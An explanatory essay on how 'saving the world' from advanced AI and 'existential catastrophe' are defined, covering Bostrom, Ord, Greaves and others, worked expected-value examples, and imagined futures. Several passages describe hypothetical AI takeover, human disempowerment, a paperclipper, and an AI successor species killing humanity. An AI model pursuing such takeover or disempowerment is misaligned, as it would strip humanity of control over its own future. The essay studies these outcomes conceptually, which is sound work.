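# What it would mean to "save the world" from advanced AI, and why the goal is hard to define

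## The goal and the terms used to state it

Many people who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe their aim as saving the world, preventing doom or reducing existential risk. They think AI systems may one day be powerful enough to kill everyone or take control of the future away from humans, and they want to prevent both. But people who use these phrases can have quite different outcomes in mind, and a plan that helps bring about one may do nothing for another, or even make it less likely.

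Suppose that at some point in this century AI systems come to run the world, including the economy, the armies and the courts. Humans are comfortable, healthy and not mistreated, but they can never take back control. Would this count as saving the world?

Someone who set out to prevent human extinction can say that the world has been saved, but someone who wanted people to go on choosing their own future has to say that it has not. Others would first want to know what the AI systems are doing with the rest of the planet, and eventually with the rest of the galaxy. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a philosophy paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a similar case in which a superintelligent AI disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* "as we have done with giant pandas". The paper classes that future as an existential catastrophe,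 but only after stipulating that it is nearly worthless. The description of the comfortable humans leaves open whether their future is nearly worthless too.

### Four choices

The goal is precise enough to act on only if it specifies which outcomes are failures, what baseline to compare them with, what period to judge them over, and whose interests count.

On the narrowest view, only extinction, the death of all humans, is a failure. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of technical research directions, Critch and Krueger (2020) focused on extinction because it is relatively concrete and people broadly agree that it matters. By that standard, the comfortable future is a success. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) used a much broader definition of failure, which covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent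 life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The comfortable future probably fails by this definition, but we can't be sure without a view of what that potential was.

The word "potential" also brings in a baseline. The comfortable future is an enormous gain compared with extinction, and many people alive today might prefer it to their present lives, but it may be an enormous loss compared with a future in which humans flourish and stay in charge. Bostrom measured from what humanity could become. He accepted the odd consequence that it would be an existential disaster if technology stopped advancing for good and people went on living more or less as they do now, even though nothing would have gotten worse. Judging a single action requires a different baseline, because what matters is the difference the action makes. *Beyond Existential Risk* therefore compares each action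 with simply wasting the time or money under a person's control.

What counts as saving the world also depends on the period considered. Bostrom separated "endurable" disasters, from which humanity can recover, from "terminal" ones. A Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be extremely horrible but still endurable in his sense. The comfortable future might count as a catastrophe only because humans never regain control. If they regained it after three hundred years, that future would no longer be terminal in Bostrom's sense, although ten or more generations would have lived and died under the machines. Critch and Krueger mostly ask about the next century, and a goal limited to that period would not cover a slow decline that ends in 2400.

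The last choice is about whose interests count. On the impersonal view, possible future people count, so the loss of all later generations is an enormous loss on top of the deaths of those now living. A person-affecting view judges an outcome by what it does to particular people, and in the versions that matter most here, those are the people alive now. Bostrom noticed that these views can disagree sharply. On the impersonal view, a smooth, safe transition to a wonderful advanced civilisation eighty years from now is close to the best news possible. But nearly everyone now alive would be dead by then, barring a breakthrough in life extension, and Bostrom conceded that if "desirable" means desirable for present people, the delay itself is a major existential risk. He declined to resolve the problem. Another question is whether the AI systems count. "Earth-originating intelligent life" is broad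 enough to include machines, while "humanity" on most readings is not.

The choices partly depend on each other. Someone who counts only people alive today has little reason to care about the year 2400, unless they expect some of those people to live that long.

### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe, in the broad sense, is an event that destroys most of the expected value of humanity's future. Existential risk is the probability of such an event. The exact definition is disputed, but the broad sense includes more than extinction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, read both Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord as including permanent stagnation, unrecoverable collapse and dystopia. Not every author treats extinction as automatically a catastrophe, since humans might leave worthwhile successors.

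An estimate of existential risk therefore covers more than the chance that everyone dies. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that figure included a world permanently stuck at a low level of technology as well as human extinction. People who share estimates of "p(doom)", an informal term for one's probability that AI leads to a very bad outcome, often don't define that outcome.

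Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The idea predates Bostrom's 2002 paper. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good. He argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and would be the last invention people needed to make, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how to control it. Most stories of AI catastrophe involve superintelligence, but Critch and Krueger think less capable or less general systems could also lead to extinction.

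An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems that do not share human values govern the world, whether or not humans survive. Disempowerment is the loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, suddenly or gradually. Lock-in is a state of the world, such as a regime or a set of values, that has become very hard to reverse. The comfortable future involves both disempowerment and lock-in. It involves a takeover only if the AI systems do not share human values, which the story does not specify. People might have willingly handed control to systems that shared their values. Bostrom lists badly programmed superintelligence as a possible cause of both extinction and a surviving but impoverished world. In the first case, it turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem. In the second, it takes over and carries out the wrong goals, but humanity survives.

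Depending on the author, alignment means that an AI system pursues what its designers or users intend, or that it pursues what is good. Burden and colleagues call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. By that definition, a system that perfectly follows a dictator's values is aligned. In a forum discussion, *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral*, one participant defended a broader usage so that AI companies would remember they have obligations beyond building machines that do what people want, but admitted that they had apparently lost the argument.

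The last basic concept is expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the only outcomes are a good future worth 100 and a catastrophe worth 0, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. The expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. Cutting the risk to 10% raises the expected value to 90. The units are arbitrary, but the impersonal view makes the gap between the two outcomes vast because it counts everyone who might ever live. As Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen explain, someone can therefore think it extremely valuable to make a particular disaster slightly less likely without thinking that disaster likely. On a person-affecting view, the calculation counts far fewer people, about eight billion, whose interests also depend on things like how soon medicine improves.

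### Where the goal came from

The fear that humans could cause their own extinction goes back at least to the 1950s, when Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warned that nuclear weapons might bring it about. The phrase "existential risk" entered the debate through Bostrom. He presented his paper in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which focused on nanotechnology and other future technologies. In a notice he sent to the institute, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he wrote of "what I call 'existential risks'". The paper appeared in 2002. Bostrom included AI in a long list of dangers, along with nuclear war, engineered viruses, asteroids and self-replicating nanotechnology, and ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the leading possible cause of extinction. He recommended developing superintelligence early, arguing that it would help against the other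 dangers and that people would have to face its own dangers sooner or later.

The paper ends with a rule that Bostrom named "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He offered it only as a rule of thumb, because there are other moral objectives. He distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. No action can eliminate the risk of extinction, so the worst case is always extinction, and maximin would have everyone act as if it were imminent. His 2013 paper defined existential risk in terms of "premature extinction" and the lost potential for "desirable future development", and kept maxipok as a rule for people pursuing the impartial good. The two papers gave people who wanted to improve the far future a single quantity to work on, the probability of avoiding existential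 disaster.

It is a simplification, and *Beyond Existential Risk* criticises it with an example in which small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and lower the value of civilisation at all future times by 5%. If an unspoiled future is worth 100, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Maxipok still favours the world government, because a 5% loss is not a catastrophe and so the rule gives it no weight.

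In a forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, one participant replied that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave worlds less than a tenth as good as those without them, so they would count as existential catastrophes and maxipok would already rule them out. If so, cases like the world government are rare and maxipok is still a decent guide. But the 5% is a stipulation and the tenth is a guess, and nobody has measured either. The disagreement is about how the values of possible futures are spread out, and this exchange does little to settle it.

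Among people who worried about AI in particular, the wording changed several times. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, citing the good it could do. The institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012, only later turned from building such systems to the safety problems they would pose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that "AI safety" has been used to mean work on catastrophes from future systems for as long as the phrase has existed. In an interview quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Critch credits research agendas of about 2015 and 2016, on robustness and accidents in ordinary machine learning, with making talk of safety normal among AI researchers. People whose real concern was extinction then used "AI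 safety" as a euphemism for it. By 2020 this had led to confusion, and Critch reports hearing many times that self-driving car navigation "is not really AI safety". "Saving the world" became a stand-in for the same concern, and is even vaguer, because one can also want to save the world from poverty or suffering, which takes different work.

Critch and Krueger's remedy was the term "existential safety", which they used to mean only the prevention of extinction. Critch prefers to call other very large harms "societal-scale risks", so that people can work on them without first agreeing on which are as bad as extinction. He also wanted to separate the goal from alignment. Drivers pollute the air they all breathe although none of them wants it polluted, and many AI systems, each faithfully serving its own user, might similarly do something fatal together. If some people meanwhile get rich very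 fast and others get poor, it is unclear whether the systems as a whole are "aligned", but one can still ask whether they led to human extinction. Even extinction can be hard to define, though. The post that quotes him gives the example of everyone replacing themselves with a digital copy of their own mind, after which it would not be obvious whether humans had gone extinct. Three years later, Burden and colleagues defined AI existential safety more broadly, to cover any risk comparable to extinction in moral significance, which reopens the debate Critch had tried to avoid about which harms are that bad.

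People also disagree about what "AI safety" should cover. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that it should include all work aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, an essay on artificial general intelligence, denies that the goal is to prevent all harms from AI. It argues that a system that won't destroy the world is easy to build, since the systems that existed when it was published met that standard, and that the hard part is building one that is safe and can also do something that matters.

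In late 2026, AI laboratories and governments are arguing over whether to slow the development of the most capable systems, and they cannot weigh a delay without making some of these choices. Someone who counts all future generations would accept a delay of a few decades for even a modest cut in risk, but for someone who counts only people now alive, and who hopes that AI will lengthen their lives, the same delay could forfeit almost everything those people stand to gain.

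### What can count as evidence

Evidence can help define "saving the world", though no experiment can establish what it means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, the assessment and improvement of concepts. They start with usage, drawing on papers and mission statements to distinguish the concept researchers believe they are applying from the one that determines what they include. They then ask which concept would best serve two purposes, explaining what unites the field's central research and helping to reduce harm from AI. Whether a definition leads people to neglect useful work is partly a factual question, but the choice of purposes is not. Critch and Krueger, for example, wanted a target that computer scientists could discuss without first settling moral philosophy, and arrived at a much narrower term. An imagined case can show that a definition of "saving the world"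 has consequences its own author would reject, and a formal model can show which assumptions a conclusion needs. Surveys, laws and company policies show where people set the boundary, and the record of research shows whether a different boundary would have changed anyone's work. A survey can measure how many respondents think people who do not yet exist should count, but it cannot settle whether they should.

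## Definitions of existential catastrophe, tested on hard cases

An existential catastrophe is roughly an event that destroys most of the expected value of humanity's future, but there are several competing definitions. The choice among them usually matters little. An asteroid that kills everybody next year, for example, is an existential catastrophe under all of them. But some definitions include tyrannies that might one day fall, harm that nobody could have foreseen, or plain bad news, while others don't.

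*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) sorts the definitions into four families, according to whether they equate existential catastrophe with premature extinction, loss of actual value, loss of expected value, or loss of potential.

### Premature extinction

Greaves finds two problems with the simplest definition of existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species. First, humanity will die out eventually because the universe will become unable to support life, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early. Second, the species could end without anything going wrong, for example if our descendants evolved into something biologists no longer called *Homo sapiens*. The same might be true if machines replaced us, provided they were intelligent and their lives could go well or badly for them. Specifying extinction "on Earth" would also be wrong, since people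 might leave this planet and thrive on others. Greaves settles on "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

A definition that covers only extinction leaves out much of what worries people. After a nuclear war, a small population might live at subsistence level and never recover advanced technology. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and make most future lives miserable. Climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without hastening extinction. Humans survive in all these futures but lose most of the value their future could have had.

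*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) adds a case in which humans do go extinct, but the extinction definition picks out the wrong moment as the catastrophe. An inescapable totalitarian regime rules for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano stops farming for decades and no humans survive. By the extinction definition, the catastrophe is the eruption. But the regime did the worst of the damage, and if the volcano hadn't caused the extinction, something else would have.

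Another problem is that not everyone thinks extinction is enormously bad. People may disagree if they hold a person-affecting view, give far more weight to suffering than to happiness, or think the harm humans do to other animals outweighs the value of human lives. Bostrom noted in 2002 that his category of sudden extinctions rests on the implicit assumption that being alive is not worse than not existing. People who reject this assumption can still want a word for permanent global tyranny.

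Greaves repairs the definition by using extinction as a benchmark. An existential catastrophe is then anything about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, whether or not humanity dies out. This only works for people who think extinction is enormously bad. Others would need a different benchmark, which she leaves open.

### Loss of value, actual and expected

We can judge how bad an event is by what it led to, or by what anyone could have expected beforehand. By the first standard, an existential catastrophe is an event that leads to the loss of "a large fraction of the value of the future of humanity". Greaves defines the value of that future as whatever value would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly, so the happiness of aliens we never meet doesn't count.

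By this definition, nobody could be sure at the time that an existential catastrophe had happened. A dictatorship that took over the world and looked permanent would be one only if it did in fact last. This uncertainty is tolerable, because people could still judge that such a takeover would probably be a catastrophe and try to prevent it. In a stranger case from Greaves, someone helps another person cross the road. This slightly changes the timing of several lives, and so which children are born, and a century later the effects lead to a permanent totalitarian takeover. Helping the pedestrian counts as an existential catastrophe because it led to the loss of nearly everything. Greaves calls this "arguably a little strange", but she doesn't think it refutes the definition. Nobody could have known the outcome, and refusing to help was just as likely to end in tyranny, so the definition gives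 people no reason to avoid helping.

One could avoid this verdict by requiring the harm to be part of the event itself, as the deaths were in the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. That would exclude the road crossing, but it would also exclude extinction, because most of the harm of extinction is the loss of lives that people would otherwise have lived afterwards. One could instead count only harm that predictably follows from the event. That excludes the road crossing and keeps extinction, but it is nearly a definition by expectation, and Greaves thinks it more natural to explicitly replace "value" with "expected value".

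Cotton-Barratt and Ord had a different reason for defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They imagined a totalitarian regime that leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping, and asked whether its arrival is an existential catastrophe. Answering no would exclude the kind of event people want to avoid, but answering yes would mean that, if humanity later escaped, a supposedly permanent loss had not been permanent. Greaves calls her version of the case *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch* and puts the chance of overthrowing the regime at about 1%.

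She turns the definition into an inequality, which in simplified notation reads:

$$E - E_C > \alpha\,(E - E_X)$$

Here E is the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C is its expected value given that the event C happens, and E_X is its expected value given that humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The left side is the loss in expected value from C, and the bracket on the right is the loss from extinction. C is an existential catastrophe if the first loss is more than the fraction α of the second.

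Suppose a free future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and a future under the dictatorship is worth 5. Before the takeover people expect the free future. After it, there is a 99% chance of a future worth 5 and a 1% chance of getting back to 100:

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95

The takeover has cost 94.05 out of 100, which makes it an existential catastrophe whether α is 50% or 90%.

Greaves suggests 90% for α, adds that 50% would also be reasonable, and doesn't mind the arbitrariness, because she thinks the ordinary concept is just as vague. But a lot can depend on it. If the chance of escape is p, the takeover costs 95 × (1 − p). With α at 90%, it is an existential catastrophe only if the chance of escape is below about 5%. With α at 50%, a regime that people have a 47% chance of overthrowing still qualifies. So two people who agree on every fact and every value can still give very different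 estimates of existential risk. (The strong world government from the example against maxipok, which cost 5% of the future's value, is nowhere near either threshold.)

Measuring losses as fractions has another odd result. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that if the regime takes over and the hope of escape later disappears, humanity has suffered two existential catastrophes. Suppose life under the regime is worth 0. The takeover then lowers the expected value from 100 to 1, and the end of hope lowers it from 1 to 0. Both events count because each destroys all or nearly all of the value that remained, although the first loss is 99 times as large. If life under the regime is worth 5, as before, the second event lowers the expected value by 0.95 out of 5.95, or 16%, and isn't an existential catastrophe. Anyone deciding where to put their effort needs to know how much value each event would destroy,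 as well as whether it counts as an existential catastrophe.

### Bad events and bad news

Expected value depends on probabilities, so it can fall just because people learn something. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022) gives the example of discovering that the universe is much smaller than we thought. There would be less room for a good future than we had supposed, so on a careless reading of the definition, the discovery itself would be an existential catastrophe.

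In Greaves's case *Secret lock-in*, a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows this. Then the rest of humanity finds out. It is natural to say that the catastrophe was the takeover and that people only learned of it later.

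Whether the definition agrees depends on what "given that the event happens" means. In conditioning, we suppose we have learned that the event happens. We discard every possible world in which it doesn't and scale up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to one. In counterfactual imaging, we ask what the event would change. We keep every possible world, with its past as it was, and work out what would follow in that world if the event happened. We then move that world's probability to the altered version or versions of it.

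Suppose the public's evidence gives a 10% chance that the regime is permanent and a 90% chance that the resistance will succeed. With the same values as before, the expected value of the future is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.5. The regime is permanent in nearly all the worlds where people find convincing proof that it is, so discovering such proof lowers the expected value to about 5. This 94% loss makes the discovery an existential catastrophe even with α at 90%.

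Under imaging, by contrast, the discovery does not lower the expected value. In the 90% of worlds where the regime can fall, finding proof of permanence would not make the regime permanent, because the proof would be convincing but misleading. The probability of permanence therefore stays at 10% and the expected value at 90.5. If the discovery made the resistance give up, imaging would include that, because it would be an effect of the discovery. The takeover itself still counts as a catastrophe when we start from the evidence people had before it happened.

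Conditioning and imaging come from decision theory, where they lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Taking just the closed box is evidence that it contains the million, but your choice can't change what is inside. People who evaluate their options by conditioning take only the closed box, while those who use imaging take both.

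Greaves prefers imaging, though she doesn't think conditioning would lead anyone to waste resources in *Secret lock-in*. Avoiding the evidence would make bad news less likely, but it would also make good news less likely. The choice between the two methods affects whether we can distinguish a catastrophe from evidence of one, which matters if people are going to count catastrophes, date them or blame someone for them.

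Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective probabilities to judge whether an event is an existential catastrophe. It would be simpler to ask whether the event makes people expect a much worse future, but extinction leaves no one whose beliefs could change, and a permanent regime that kept its secret would never qualify. In *Secret lock-in*, the objective chance of recovery fell when the regime took over, and the later discovery doesn't lower it further.

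It is hard to say what these chances are. If physics is deterministic, the future that happens had a probability of 1 all along. Greaves therefore looks to the chances people talk about when they describe politics or coin flips, as when President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. She then has to ask whether the relevant chances are those of chemistry, psychology or social science. She leans towards evidential probabilities, the ones a body of evidence supports regardless of what anyone believes. But these work badly for past events. If a tyranny became permanent in 2010 and everyone has known it since, the evidence in 2023 already includes it, so supposing that it happened makes no difference to the expected value. One answer is to use the evidence from before it happened.

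Whether risk is judged subjectively or objectively also affects which past events count as existential risks. Bostrom uses a subjective standard, so he counts the first atomic bomb test as the first man-made existential risk, because there was some concern at the time that it might ignite the atmosphere. By an objective standard the risk was zero, since igniting the atmosphere turned out to be physically impossible.

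### Loss of potential

Most writers on existential risk define it in terms of lost potential. Bostrom (2013) calls a risk existential if it threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop in desirable ways. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, shortened this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction because an extinct humanity has no potential. For Ord, humanity loses its potential when it gets locked into a bad set of futures, which can be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world with civilisation intact but in a terrible form. Bostrom had earlier (2002) sorted existential disasters into "bangs", which are sudden extinctions; "crunches", in which humanity survives but never develops into something more advanced; "shrieks", in which it does, but only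 in a very narrow form; and "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation gradually loses what we value.

The wording has spread to the literature on AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adopts Ord's definition, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses existential catastrophe to distinguish irreversible losses of control from those that people might still contain.

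The most natural definition of potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. By this definition, the dictatorship with the escape hatch involves no loss of potential. The best possible future is worth 100 before the takeover and still worth 100 afterwards, because people might escape. The expected value, however, drops to 5.95.

The two definitions also lead to opposite priorities. If the regime later removes the tiny chance of escape, the best possible future falls from 100 to 5. By this measure, the takeover itself causes no loss, while removing the chance of escape causes a loss of 95. The takeover reduces expected value by 94.05, and removing the chance of escape reduces it by only 0.95. Someone who wanted to protect potential in the sense of the best possible future would have no reason to resist the takeover as long as the regime left a tiny chance of escape.

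Greaves adds that perhaps nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. A quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate humanity, atom for atom, after extinction. If that possibility counts, even extinction leaves our potential intact.

A definition can exclude possibilities that remote. Carlsmith's does so by defining existential catastrophe as a drastic fall in the value of "the trajectories along which human civilization could realistically develop". But whether a future is realistic must depend on its probability. If a future needs a 5% chance to be realistic, then a regime that people have a 4% chance of overthrowing destroys almost all of humanity's potential, and one with a 6% chance destroys none of it. It makes more sense to weight the value of each future by its probability, which gives expected value. The threshold α is also a sharp cutoff, but it applies to a total that changes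 smoothly as the chance of escape changes.

In a note, Ord considers another reading of "potential": how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this reading because it leaves out many catastrophes, such as permanent dictatorship, that people fear precisely because they don't expect humanity to act at its best.

She concludes that a definition by potential, once sensibly made precise, amounts to a definition by expected value. She admits that the argument isn't conclusive, and someone may yet find a fourth reading. I think the escape hatch alone rules out the first reading, which is the one most people would assume. The word "potential" does have the advantage that people can use it without calculating anything. But neither "potential" nor "value" specifies what we should want. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" in their definition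 means whatever we care about, and that "desirable" served the same purpose in Bostrom's.

### Permanence and existential hope

*Short-lived astronomical suffering* is a hard case for the expected-value definition. A powerful sadist creates more people this century than are expected to live after 2200, and tortures them all their lives. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 things return to normal. If there are enough victims, their suffering outweighs everything good in the rest of the future, and the expected value falls as far as it would with extinction. Under the inequality, this is an existential catastrophe even though humanity recovers completely.

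Greaves is inclined to exclude this case by requiring the loss to be permanent. Someone alive in 2201 would still have the whole normal future ahead, so the loss is not permanent if we ask, at each date, what the future from then on is worth. Her preferred definition is an event that causes the "permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity", with evidential probabilities, counterfactual imaging, and immediate painless extinction as the baseline. This excludes an event as bad as extinction. She accepts that because none of the cases that worry people in reality are like this one, and a narrower definition directs attention to the cases that do worry them. The loss must also be permanent in expectation rather than in fact. Otherwise, a lucky escape from the dictatorship would once again mean that the takeover had never been a catastrophe.

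Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead call the escape an existential eucatastrophe, an event after which there is much more expected value than before. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. In the worked example, the escape raises the expected value from 5.95 to 100, so the takeover was a catastrophe, but the escape later made up for it. The origin of life was probably also an existential eucatastrophe. They call the chance of such an event existential hope, by analogy with existential risk, the chance of an existential catastrophe.

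Raising existential hope and lowering existential risk are often the same goal. Suppose a good outcome is worth 100, a poor one is worth 10, and each has a 50% chance, so the expected value is 55. Securing the good outcome would raise the expected value by 45, losing it would lower it by 45, and anything that makes it more likely both raises hope and lowers risk. If the good outcome already has a 95% chance, the expected value is 95.5. Losing it would lower that by 85.5, but securing it would add only 4.5, which is hardly a eucatastrophe. Greaves also notes that one could call settling another planet a eucatastrophe without calling the failure to ever settle one a catastrophe, because only the first is an event.

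### Narrowing, splitting or dropping the term

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human extinction. They find that both critics and defenders of the idea switch between the terms "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential", and they argue that the current debate is mostly about extinction.

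One of their examples is Carlsmith, who they say does not define existential risk and focuses on disempowerment that ends in extinction. But the 2022 version of his report loosely defines existential catastrophe, and its argument includes the premise that the permanent, unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans would be one. Restricting the term would make that premise false by definition unless the humans also died.

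Restricting "existential risk" to extinction makes claims easier to understand and check, but it leaves permanent tyranny and irreversible collapse without a name. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise people to say "extinction risk" when they mean extinction, which provides most of the same benefit and keeps "existential risk" available for the wider class.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) instead divides existential catastrophe into three endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment. The endpoints can overlap, but evidence for one is not evidence for another. For example, a process that wrecks the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill every survivor, and a healthy, prosperous population might still have lost all influence over its future.

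The split also helps avoid the mistake of multiplying probabilities as if the endpoints were independent. Suppose that, after some AI disaster, humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding each of the three endpoints. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, if the endpoints are independent, 90% if they always occur together, and 70% if no two ever occur together.

The split leaves cases like the escape hatch unsettled. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a low chance of recovery does not make a collapse irreversible, so a dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling has not reached an endpoint. They also leave open how influence is distributed among people. If a human dictator's power counts as human influence, a permanent dictatorship might not be disempowerment. If people survive, prosper and stay in charge but make poor use of their future, they reach none of the three endpoints.

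Arepo (2022), a pseudonymous forum user, would drop the term "existential catastrophe". The post, *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, objects that such an event need not threaten anyone's existence or seem catastrophic to anyone alive. A civilisation that lived happily on Earth until the Sun died, and never spread to other stars, could qualify. So could the universal adoption of a moral view that sees no need to create more happy people. These cases are also hard to fit into the definitions in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, which treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk and defines catastrophic risk by widespread and significant harm.

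Arepo also objects that "unrecoverable" is a matter of degree. Even the 2008 financial crisis may have made it slightly less likely that civilisation will ever settle the stars, and on some assumptions our chances are already poor enough to call our present state unrecoverable. Arepo would prefer to ask how much each setback lowers those chances, and to reserve categories for differences in kind, like the one between plants and animals, rather than differences in size, like the one between mountains and hills.

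Dropping the term gets rid of α. The loss is 94.05 for the dictatorship and 5 for the world government, and nobody has to decide which of them the term covers. But the chance of settling the stars is a poor measure of value, since a tyranny might settle them too. Arepo concedes that a totalitarian government ruling the universe until its end doesn't fit the scheme, and assumes that a civilisation which spreads will be reasonably benign. People also need categories to make plans. Someone preparing for a loss of control over AI has good reason to distinguish cases that leave time for repair from those that don't, even if the line between them is blurred.

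In the comments on the post, one participant objected that the word "humanity" leads readers to forget other sentient beings. Another replied with a passage in which Ord explains that he does not mean the word to exclude animals or our successors, and that he singles out humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. The first answered that many readers never see this explanation. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) supports this to some extent. She quotes Bostrom's broader wording about intelligent life but deliberately writes about "humanity" because most of the literature and the public debate do.

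*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects instead that Bostrom's scheme excludes genocide by definition, because genocide destroys a people rather than all of humankind. Bostrom classes genocide as a local risk that is terminal for its victims, and he says that calling a global risk endurable does not make it acceptable. The exclusion does harm only if people use "existential" to decide which atrocities deserve their attention, rather than just to describe the scope and permanence of a loss.

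## Which AI futures count as failure: arguments from imagined cases

A definition of existential catastrophe can specify how much value an event must destroy to qualify, but people still have to decide which futures would be valuable. Writers on AI risk often do this by imagining a particular future and asking whether humanity would have failed if it came about.

The essayist John David Pressman sometimes gave a p(doom) of 12% in private, with the caveat that "doom" covered several different things. In *Varieties of Doom* he separates seven of them:

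- Machines become better company than other people, as well as better artists and workers, and humans are lonely and feel inferior.
- The hope of a life without ageing or death comes to nothing.
- Wars with autonomous weapons kill people faster than births replace them.
- An AI species wipes out humanity and takes its place.
- A "paperclipper", an AI with a pointless goal such as making paperclips, converts all matter into its product.
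- Somebody discovers a "recipe for ruin", a technology that destroys civilisation.
- AI keeps people alive and tortures them.

Pressman thinks that people who stop believing in one of these often move their worry to another, which is partly why arguments about AI risk rarely change anyone's mind.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne look a few thousand years ahead and divide the possibilities differently. They count three outcomes as failures to survive: extinction; near-extinction, in which the population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years; and loss of autonomy, in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices. They do not count mere loss of control, in which AI systems govern humans but leave them a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. They let readers substitute their own terms, and note that counting fewer outcomes as doom makes doom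 less probable.

### Replacement by AI successors

Some people would call it success if machines with good lives gradually replaced humans and nobody was killed or forced to do anything. Pressman considers a much harder case, in which the successors kill everyone.

Pressman imagines two buttons. The collapse button has a 15% chance of killing about 95% of people and permanently ending industrial civilisation, because the survivors would no longer have easy access to fossil fuels. In that case, a small population would live on for tens of thousands of years and then die out. The successor button has a 10% chance that an AI species kills everyone, spreads through the universe and builds a future 70% as good as the one humans would have built. Pressman uses the collapse button to represent a 30-year pause in AI, during which he fears a nuclear war, and the successor button to represent going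 ahead.

If a future in which neither disaster happens is worth 1, and a permanent collapse is worth about 0, the expected values are:

Collapse button: 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85

Successor button: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.97

Pressman values the collapse at about zero because so few people would ever live. A population of 580 million that lasted a million years would have 5.8 × 10¹⁴ years of life in total. Bostrom estimates that humans could have at least 10³⁴ years of life by settling the universe.

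Someone whose standard is the survival of humanity would press the collapse button, because it guarantees that there will be humans for tens of thousands of years. But "human survival" can also mean the survival of the people alive today. On average, the collapse button kills 14.25% of them (0.15 × 0.95) and the successor button kills 10%, so the successor button is better by that standard.

Several readers thought the 70% was far too high, and one thought it should be at least ten times lower. They argued that a future missing just one human value might lose nearly everything, because human values don't simply add up. Successors who shared every human value except the wish for new experiences might fill the universe with copies of a single perfect moment. If successors weren't conscious, their civilisation would be busy, but nobody in it would enjoy anything.

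Pressman estimates the chance that we would recognise the successors as valuable. He gives an 80% chance that they would be conscious, 90% that there would be more than one of them, 99% that they would care about each other if they wanted to have fun, 90% that they could get bored, 80% that they wouldn't just seize control of their own reward signal, and 90% that they would keep learning. The product is 46%, which he lowers to about a third because the list is incomplete. Multiplying the numbers assumes the traits are independent, which they probably aren't. Another reader pointed out that an AI could have all of these traits and still want nothing but paperclips.

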